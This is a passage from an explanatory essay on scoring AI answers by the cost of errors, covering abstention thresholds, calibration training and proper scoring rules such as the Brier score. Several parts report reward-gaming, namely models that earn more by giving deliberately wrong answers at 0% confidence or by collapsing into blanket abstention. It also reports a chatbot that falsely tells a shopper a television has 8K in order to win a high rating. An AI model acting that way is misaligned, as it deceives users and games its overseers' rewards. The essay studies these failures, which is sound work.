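| High vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

The rating for the same advice fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" when the judge was told that the reader was highly vulnerable. For the least vulnerable readers, the generic rating was, if anything, too low. A single rating for all readers ignores these differences, just as a single confidence threshold ignores differences in how answers are used.

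In one example, a user asked how to get in shape for a big event, and the model recommended a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. That advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could seriously harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. This can happen even if everything in the advice is true, so the experiment measures how the harm from advice varies with the reader, and only indirectly how the harm from a factual error does.

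The researchers then tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. For each topic, they asked 100 regular users of language models which of the 14 factors they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals which were most relevant to safe advice. They then wrote new prompts that included one, three or five of the top factors from either list, and had the same three models answer them.

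Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the generic rating. Scores for medium-vulnerability users rose very little. It made no significant difference which list the factors came from. The lists were similar, with an average of 4.5 of the top five factors matching for health topics and 3.75 for financial ones, so people said they would mention most of what professionals considered important. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining gap arose because the models made too little use of those details or because the judge was reacting to other details in the full profile.

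Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, partly because getting experts to agree on such ratings would take extensive training. They are somewhat reassured that the pattern was the same for all three models and both subjects. But one judge rated everything, so the pattern would also be consistent if that judge simply lowered its scores whenever a profile mentioned debt or illness. The direction of the effect is very plausible, but its two-point size is much less certain.

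### What happens when people use the answers

A judge with a full profile still sees only the model's answer, but the harm depends on what a person does next. Andrew Bean and colleagues measured this in a randomized study of 1,298 members of the UK public, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants read medical scenarios and had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or treat the problem at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

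| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. From a test of the models alone, we would have wrongly expected them to be a great help in identifying conditions. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score in the first row wouldn't show that.

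The conversations suggest why the gap was so large. Participants often left out important symptoms, and when a model did mention the right condition, participants didn't always include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

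## Telling the model and the scorer what an error costs

Every scoring rule sets how much an error counts, but a model taking a test usually isn't told the rule. A student in that position couldn't tell whether to guess. One remedy is to state the rule alongside the question.

### Open rubrics

A question has an *open rubric* if it states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions count. In one version, Kalai and colleagues tell the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below 75%, and tell it that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. A right answer then scores 1, abstaining scores 0.75 and a wrong answer scores 0. Although no score is negative, the incentive is the same as with an error penalty L of 3, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

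A comparison of two older OpenAI models shows how much an unstated rule about guessing can distort results. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest, so o4-mini ranked higher on accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower before because it abstained more often, although it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

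For their main experiment, in February 2026, the researchers gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way of catching hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and compares the two answers. If they agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The idea is that a model inventing a birthday will often invent a different one the second time.

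Each cell in the table gives the average score without this check, followed by the score with it.

| | Accuracy, rule unstated | Score at L = 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
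| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The gap between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut that share from 28% to 9% but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject the check. When the rule was stated, the check raised every score in the table.

Some of that improvement comes from a change in procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so in that condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers. The 0.61 and the 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro therefore come from different uses of the second answer. The comparison is fair for showing what a system can do once it is told the penalty, but it doesn't show that the original check improves accuracy.

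Stating the rule also helped without any check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The results were much worse at higher prices. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. In all cases but one, the models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. A formula in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes it easy to see by how much. If a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, then

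average score = share of questions answered × (share of those answers that are right − t)

This differs from the penalty scale only by a constant factor, so a negative score means the same on both. When the instructions asked for 90% confidence, fewer than 90% of the answers each model chose to give were right. These questions are hard, but so are many questions about an obscure hospital administrator.

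### How closely models follow a stated price

To take account of a stated penalty for errors, a model has to find an answer, estimate how likely it is to be right and compare that estimate with the threshold. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) investigated where models fail in this process. They gave six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions and told them how many points right and wrong answers would score. Refusing always scored 0.

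| Right answer | Wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 89% |
| +1 | −4 | 80% |
| +4 | −1 | 20% |
| +8 | −1 | 11% |

Each question had four options, so even a random guess was right 25% of the time. In the last two settings, the models should have answered everything.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, telling the models how many points were at stake made little difference. In the harshest setting, they averaged −3.66 when they weren't told the points and −3.47 when they were, although refusing every question would have scored 0. The researchers also tried an extreme setting in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could only lower the score, but the models refused just 6 to 42% of the questions.

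The models could weigh odds and payoffs, but mostly failed to do so when they also had a science question to answer. When the researchers replaced the questions with a plain gamble among four options, the models refused 93 to 99% of the time in that extreme setting.

Wu, Tam and colleagues therefore split the work into separate calls to the model. The model produced an answer in the first call, estimated its confidence in the second, and decided whether to give the answer in the third. This raised the average GPQA score in the harshest setting from −3.47 to −1.31, a large improvement but still worse than not answering. Two newer models built for step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate calls to do better.

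Splitting the work slightly lowered scores in the lenient settings, because the models kept refusing questions that were worth a guess. Some refusals in the strict settings were mistaken too. In one sampled output, a model was 95% confident and would lose 8 points for an error. Answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.55 points on average, but the model reasoned that the potential loss outweighed the gain. So a model that reacts to high stakes may be reacting to the size of the penalty without accounting for how likely an error is.

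*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later reported that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made it best to abstain often. The models in Kalai and colleagues' study at least moved in the right direction. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the open rubric states the threshold and rewards abstaining, whereas a bare penalty leaves the model to work out the threshold.

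Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, compared the effects of the different payoffs directly. They gave GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and announced points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With three payoffs, answering is worthwhile when

p > (penalty + reward for abstaining) / (reward for a right answer + penalty)

The table shows this threshold next to what the model did. When the model abstained, the researchers asked again and forced a guess, to count how many correct answers it would have given.

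| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best threshold | False share of answers given | Share of right answers not held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Making the stated penalty a hundred times larger should have made the model abstain on nearly every question it wasn't certain about, but the share of its answers that were false hardly changed. Only a large reward for abstaining had much effect, and even then the model answered many questions when it should have answered none. A directory company using this model would have done almost nothing to protect people like the sister by raising the stated penalty.

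Plain guidance had a larger effect. Zong and colleagues added five principles to the prompt, including one against making assumptions without evidence. With the ordinary payoffs, this lowered the false share from 42% to 36% and the share of questions answered from 68% to 56%. The principles don't specify a penalty for errors, so they can make a model more careful but don't set how careful it should be for a particular page.

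A rise in abstention can also come from the format of the request. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from successive stages of their training. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Moon also gave the extra line to eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and changing the threshold barely affected how often they abstained.

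Despite Moon's results, these models' confidence carries information, but it is difficult to get a model to compare it with a number in the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models they studied. According to Moon's summary of their work, large models also abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

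A program outside the model can make that comparison. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to turn the reply into a realistic probability, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, Moon kept answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right.

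The procedure depends on suitable questions for the adjustment. When Moon fitted the adjustment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than never answering. A company that tuned its threshold on questions about famous people could have the same problem with questions about local officials.

### Training one model for many thresholds

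Training might do what a prompt can't. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a single model that could work at any threshold, a goal they call behavioral calibration. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and math problems with known answers.

They first drew a threshold t at random for each problem, stated it in the prompt and rewarded the model by the matching rule: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t / (1 − t) for an error. This failed because the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was, and it abstained too much even when errors carried no penalty. The researchers attribute this to a noisy training signal. The penalty is a likely source of the noise. It is 1 when t is 0.5 and 99 when t is 0.99, so one error can outweigh dozens of ordinary answers.

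Their second method takes the threshold out of the prompt.

1. The model answers the problem and states its confidence, p.
2. The reward calculation considers every threshold from 0 to 1. Where t is at or below p, it counts the model as having answered, and where t is above p, as having abstained.
3. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 2t − 1. This creates the same incentive as the earlier rule but keeps every score between −1 and 1.
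4. The average over all thresholds becomes the reward.

Suppose every threshold is equally likely and the answer is right. Each threshold t below p contributes 1, for a total of p. Each threshold above p contributes 2t − 1, for a total of p − p². The reward for a right answer is therefore 2p − p², and the same calculation gives −p² for a wrong one.

The model now does best by being honest about its confidence. If it gets 70% of problems like this one right, stating confidence p earns on average

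0.7 × (2p − p²) − 0.3 × p² = 1.4p − p²

A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.40 if it claims certainty, 0.45 if it claims 50% confidence, and 0.49, the maximum, if it claims 70%. An honest model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.81, so there is still an incentive to solve more problems.

People can wait to choose a threshold until they use the model. The same model could serve the brother's chat with a threshold of 0.5 and the directory page with a threshold of 0.95, while a separate program drops anything below the threshold.

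The researchers tested the method on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The middle column below gives the chance that a right answer received higher stated confidence than a wrong one. The last column gives the share of problems on which the model, abstaining below 50% confidence, either answered correctly or avoided an error.

| | Accuracy without abstaining | Right answer had higher confidence | Good outcomes at t = 0.5 |
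|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 36.1% | 78.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, behavioral calibration | 39.5% | 90.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 70.6% | 71.8% |

One model was much better than GPT-5 at recognizing its own failures, though it solved far fewer problems. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 100 problems, but the improvement over ordinary training is too large to attribute to chance.

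The ability carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the model trained on mathematics gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 56% before training and 84% for GPT-5. A measure of the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still very large. The model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly. A directory with a threshold of 0.95 uses only the top of the confidence scale, so its owner would need to know how often the model's claims about people are true when its stated confidence is 95%.

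Wu, Liu and colleagues also trained versions that attach a confidence to each step of a solution, which is closer to what a biography needs. They had no labels for the separate steps, so they combined the confidences into one figure and based the reward on it. Multiplying the confidences lets the model be overconfident about each step, since ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which may be about right for the whole solution. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify the weakest step. That version gave right steps higher confidence than wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 74% for multiplication and 62% without the training. Their program highlights a doubtful step rather than deleting it, because a proof with a missing step makes no sense, whereas a biography would usually still make sense without the sentence about falsified accounts.

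Moon's experiments suggest that training with the threshold in the prompt may have some promise but is fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" made this version answer 93% of questions at 0.75. A customer who wanted short entries for a directory could accidentally make the model answer many questions it would otherwise have declined.

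### Training at a single price

A simpler approach is to train with one fixed penalty for errors. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so L is always 1 and the threshold is always 50%.

During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the learning algorithm favors those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention. If the reward is −1 for anything other than a right answer, the two score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more likely. In a group with one abstention and one right answer, the abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely. Training therefore pushes the model to abstain more on questions it can't answer and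 less on those it can.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions from the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents to consult. With the three-way reward, wrong answers fell from 43.5% before training to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-way reward raised right answers further, to 60.3%, but left wrong answers at 39.5%. On these figures, the three-way reward is better wherever a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

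That covers most uses, but the trained model gives too many wrong answers for some of them. About 74% of the answers it gave were right, so it would score below zero whenever L was more than about 2.9. The directory page needed an L of 19.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that 0 gave the best balance. The table shows their results on CRAG and the scores the same answers would get with a penalty of 3.

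| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

When L is 1, the penalty the researchers used to judge the models, the model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining does best. When L is 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best, and it is the only one that scores higher than abstaining on every question. This matches the threshold rule, since a reward of 0.5 for abstaining makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The researchers' conclusion therefore holds for one value of L, and a developer whose model will be used differently should train with a different reward. The researchers also say that the weight on abstention in their score should depend on the deployment.

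Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, propose choosing the penalty by domain, for example 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. Moon reports that in their experiments a single model that was told the penalty responded to it only weakly, while models each trained for one penalty outperformed an outside threshold at high penalties. Separate models may therefore be worth training where errors do serious harm. But the domain is only a rough guide to how an answer will be used. A medical student's homework can consist of diagnosis questions, and a biography may be written as a pastime or for publication.

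High penalties can also make training fail. If a model becomes so cautious that it abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts score 0 and none is above the group's average. Nothing in the reward then encourages the model to answer again. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study this kind of collapse into permanent abstention in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. Developers who want a very careful model therefore can't keep raising the penalty and expect it to still answer what it knows.

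### Giving the scorer the context

If the reward is the same for a private chat and a public page, training does not encourage a model to treat them differently, even when the prompt specifies which one the answer is for. The scorer's input must also include how the answer will be used.

This is easy when each question has a known answer, because the program that marks the answer can look up the penalty for the stated use and subtract it. Scoring a biography requires a reward model or a model judge, and the judgments behind it have to take the use into account. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Silviu Pitis and colleagues, proposes first settling on a context, then judging which answer is better in that context.

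When labelers in the biography example had to imagine the use, 70% preferred the specific version, which includes the accusation, and the reward model scored it 0.85 higher than the cautious version for every use. Suppose instead that the labelers and the reward model are both given the use. Perhaps 90% of labelers would prefer the specific version for a private chat, while 95% would prefer the cautious one for the directory page. The reward model would then score the specific version 2.20 higher for the chat and 2.94 lower for the page, which is the right ranking for both uses.

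Even then, the size of the gap wouldn't reflect how much harm a published error does. Once labelers know how the answer will be used, asking them how much they would pay for the better version could help, provided they also count the sister's losses.

A reward model also has to use the context it receives. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests how well reward models adapt to users' values and preferences, partly with answers rewritten to be easier or harder to read while keeping the same ideas and arguments. A scorer can apply a stated preference for simple language by checking the vocabulary. Context such as "this text will go on a public page" is harder to use, because the scorer must infer which faults publication makes worse.

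A rubric can state how serious an error is for a particular use. If a model writes a rubric for each prompt, the developer can tell it how the answer will be used so that it doesn't have to guess. For the directory page, the rubric could deduct 19 points for an accusation without a reliable source, and for the brother's chat it could deduct 1. A judge would then only have to find the accusation and check for a source, while the harder decision of how many points to deduct would fall to whoever sets the deductions.

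### Where the numbers come from

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence threshold in real prompts, so tests with unstated rules are more realistic in that respect. They add that a test could leave the rule unstated and score answers by the real costs of errors, to see whether a model can judge severity for itself. The brother certainly won't state a penalty when he asks his question. A company that builds a product can more easily tell the model how its answers will be used, because it can do so once in its standing instructions.

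Knowing how an answer will be used isn't enough to decide how many points an error should lose. According to *UtilityBench* (2026), one recent measure lets different errors have different costs but assumes that someone has already worked those costs out. Wu, Tam and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. A patient's other illnesses can make a wrong decision far more dangerous, but medical records describe them in words, so either a person has to turn the description into a score or the model has to learn to weigh it.

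*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a general severity scale that runs from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. For example, giving the wrong country of origin for a person is a moderate error (2.0), and citing the wrong law in reply to a legal question is a major one (3.0). Two model judges score each answer, and a third joins if their scores differ by more than a point.

The judges receive the answer, a correct reference answer and the scale, so they rate an error by what it would do to a typical reader. The rating also depends heavily on whether the error is central to the answer. One false sentence about falsified accounts in an otherwise accurate biography might therefore get about the same rating as a wrong country of origin. We still wouldn't know how to convert even a perfect rating into an amount of harm, because the scale doesn't imply that an error rated 3.0 does exactly one and a half times the harm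 of one rated 2.0.

A stated use can also be false. The directory company wants a full page and loses little from an error, so it has a reason to describe its request as a private draft. Neither the model nor the scorer can detect the false description from the request.

False labels would hurt honest users too. Suppose a fifth of the requests marked "private" actually end up on public pages. If the penalty for an error is 1 in private use and 19 in publication, the average penalty for requests marked "private" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 19, or 4.6. A developer who knew this would raise the confidence threshold for those requests from 50% to about 82%, and people who really were asking in private would lose every claim with confidence between those two levels.

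## Training on calibrated confidence or on consequences

A developer who can't find out how people will use an answer, or can't trust what they say about it, may prefer not to set an error penalty in advance. The developer could instead train the model to report how likely its claims are to be true and leave the decision to whoever uses the answer, as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do. Or the developer could wait until someone has acted on the answer, in reality or in a simulation, and score it by what happened.

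### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if stating anything else gives a worse one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. The score is (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better.

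Suppose 70% of a model's claims about administrators' careers are true. The table compares the Brier score with the absolute error, which is the distance between p and y.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the model's expected Brier score is best when it states 70% confidence. Its expected absolute error is best when it claims to be certain, so training on absolute error would make the model overconfident, even though that measure looks just as reasonable.

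The same holds for any share q of true claims. The average Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different confidence, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q.

### The uses built into the Brier score

The Brier score can be written as an average over every possible confidence threshold t, so it implicitly accounts for how much an error matters, even though its usual formula contains neither t nor an error penalty L.

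Suppose a reader acts on a claim when its stated confidence p is above the reader's threshold t. Acting on a false claim gives the reader a loss of t, and ignoring a true one gives a loss of 1 − t. The ratio of these losses, t / (1 − t), is the penalty L for the threshold t.

If the claim is true (y = 1), the readers who lose are those whose thresholds lie above p, because they ignore it. Averaging their losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

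∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)² / 2

If the claim is false (y = 0), the readers who lose are those with thresholds below p, because they act on it:

∫ from 0 to p of t dt = p² / 2

Both results are half of (p − y)². The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this result to work from 1966. (Their statement of it leaves out the factor of 2, which *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) includes.)

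A model trained on the Brier score is therefore trained for a particular distribution of uses. In half of them, an error does less harm than a right answer does good. Only one in twenty has a threshold as high as the directory page's 0.95.

The calculation also gives every use the same total stakes, because the two costs always add up to 1. In the invented figures for the biography example, a right answer was worth 26 units to a private reader and an error cost 26, for a total of 52. On the public page, the figures were about 370 and 7,000. A score based on these totals would weight a decision about the public page roughly 140 times as heavily as one about the private chat, but the Brier score weights them equally.

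None of this would matter if the model were perfectly calibrated, because each user could apply their own threshold to the same number. But training never achieves perfect calibration, and the scoring rule affects which errors remain. If a model states 97% for claims that are true 90% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.0049 worse than if it stated 90%. Stating 57% for claims that are true 50% of the time worsens the score by the same amount. However, only the first error pushes the claim past the directory's threshold, so the directory publishes the accusation online.

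The logarithmic score, which is also proper, treats these cases differently. It is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Stating 97% when the true probability is 90% adds 0.053 to the expected penalty, while stating 57% when it is 50% adds 0.010. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the logarithmic score also averages over thresholds, but it gives threshold t a weight of 1 / (t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. It therefore suits uses where one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other.

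A developer who knows roughly how answers will be used can restrict the average to a range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues derive versions of both scores that do this, partly in response to medical statisticians who had criticized the Brier score for including thresholds no doctor would use. The range might be 5% to 20% for some treatment decisions and 90% to 99% for a directory of officials. This is a sensible compromise when the exact threshold is unknown, but someone still has to choose the range.

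*U-Calibration* (2023) proves that optimizing forecasts for a single scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee low regret for every user whose losses from errors are unknown, while well-calibrated forecasts can. A developer serving such users should therefore check calibration directly rather than rely on a good average Brier score.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

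Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, reasons about how sure it is and states a confidence p. The reward is

reward = y − (p − y)²

A right answer receives a reward of 1 − (1 − p)², and a wrong one receives −p². Behavioral calibration gives the same reward when every threshold is equally likely, although Damani and colleagues started from the theory of forecasting.

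The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

The table gives accuracy and calibration error. To calculate the error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.37 means confidence differed from accuracy by 37 percentage points on average.

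| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

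On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In models trained on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy stayed at about 73%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained on confidence to skip that analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, which is still low, and its answers were less than half as long.

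A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always gave 62% as its confidence would have no calibration error, but a directory couldn't use that confidence to decide which claims to post. On HotpotQA, the new model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%. That is useful, but many true claims would still fall below a strict threshold.

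The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is a bigger problem. If a model were overconfident by that much when it stated 95% confidence, only about 74% of those claims would be true. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar questions the model could give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

Averages can hide the errors that matter most to a publisher. *BAS* (2026) reports that models with similar calibration errors can differ greatly in how well their confidence supports decisions, because some make rare mistakes with very high confidence. Even frontier models remained prone to severe overconfidence, though adjusting their stated confidence afterward helped. In training, *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

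### When giving up earns more than trying

The point for a right answer is essential to this reward because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some sources missing. The second column of the table shows when the model would, in theory, get more reward for deliberately answering wrongly and reporting no confidence than for trying to answer correctly. The other columns give accuracy.

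| Reward | When giving up earns more | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | Unless certain of being right | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and twice the Brier score | Below a 50% chance of being right | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and logarithmic score | Below a 65% chance of being right | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

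Doubling the weight on the Brier score more than halved accuracy on the hard questions but reduced it much less on the easy ones, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

A developer might double that weight only to improve calibration. But with this particular reward, doubling the weight also makes the model score better by declining to answer when its confidence is below 50%, just as a fixed error penalty of 1 does. The model would then withhold guesses from someone who wanted them, such as a person brainstorming answers to a crossword clue, and applying a threshold afterward could not recover the withheld guesses.

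Tan and colleagues also describe rewards that punish confident errors more heavily without giving a model an incentive to give up. For an answer given with confidence p, one of these rewards gives p points if it is right and p + ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore loses 1.40 points at 90% confidence and 3.62 at 99%, compared with 0.81 and 0.98 under Damani and colleagues' reward. The heavier penalty better suits uses like the directory page. On three of the four datasets, training with this reward gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training. On the fourth, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy on roughly the easiest third was 33%, compared with 53% for ordinary training. The reward gives a model no reason to answer badly, but it can still be hard to train on.

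### Rewarding text by what readers conclude from it

A biography makes many claims, so a single confidence figure isn't enough. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to solve this. It trained Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, to express confidence within its paragraphs and rewarded it according to what a reader could learn from them.

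1. The model wrote many drafts in response to each request. A second model combined them into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how many drafts contained each claim. The researchers then trained Llama to imitate these summaries.
2. Llama wrote new paragraphs. For each one, a program standing in for a reader received a related trivia question and used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

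The reward is −0.11 if the paragraph leads the reader to give the right answer a 90% chance, and −4.6 if the reader gives it only a 1% chance. The reward therefore depends on what the reader comes to believe, which is more directly connected to harm than the text itself.

The researchers then had the model write biographies of 500 people, a task it had not trained on. In a paragraph about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, who is South African, it wrote "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Across the biographies, it was more accurate and better calibrated than a model trained only to get facts right. The researchers note that their models tended to make less precise claims, which probably explains some of the gain in accuracy. A vague claim is safer than an invented date, but "she left after questions about the accounts" could hurt the sister almost as much as an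 outright accusation of fraud.

Band and colleagues also tested the trivia paragraphs on human readers, whose forecasts closely matched the simulated ones. This is encouraging but limited evidence that people use stated confidence well. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, and many of the confidence statements were plain percentages. So the test showed that people can work out a probability from a paragraph, but not that they would make a sensible decision with it. In Andrew Bean and colleagues' medical study, participants sometimes failed to use a correct diagnosis the model gave them, and they could just as easily overlook a confidence statement such as "60% likely".

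A reader who understands the reported probability perfectly may still choose a threshold that is bad for someone else. In the board member's private chat, the right threshold was almost 99%, mostly because of the sister's losses. If the board member counted only their own average loss of 40 units, against a gain of 100 from a right answer, L would be 0.4 and they would want to hear the accusation at any confidence above 29%. Reporting a probability leaves the choice of threshold to the board member, who has little reason to count the sister's losses.

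### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delayed the feedback. They argue that someone who rates an answer immediately is partly predicting its consequences, and that the answer itself can influence the prediction. If a chatbot falsely tells a shopper that a television has the 8K resolution they need, the shopper will be pleased and give the chatbot a high rating before finding out.

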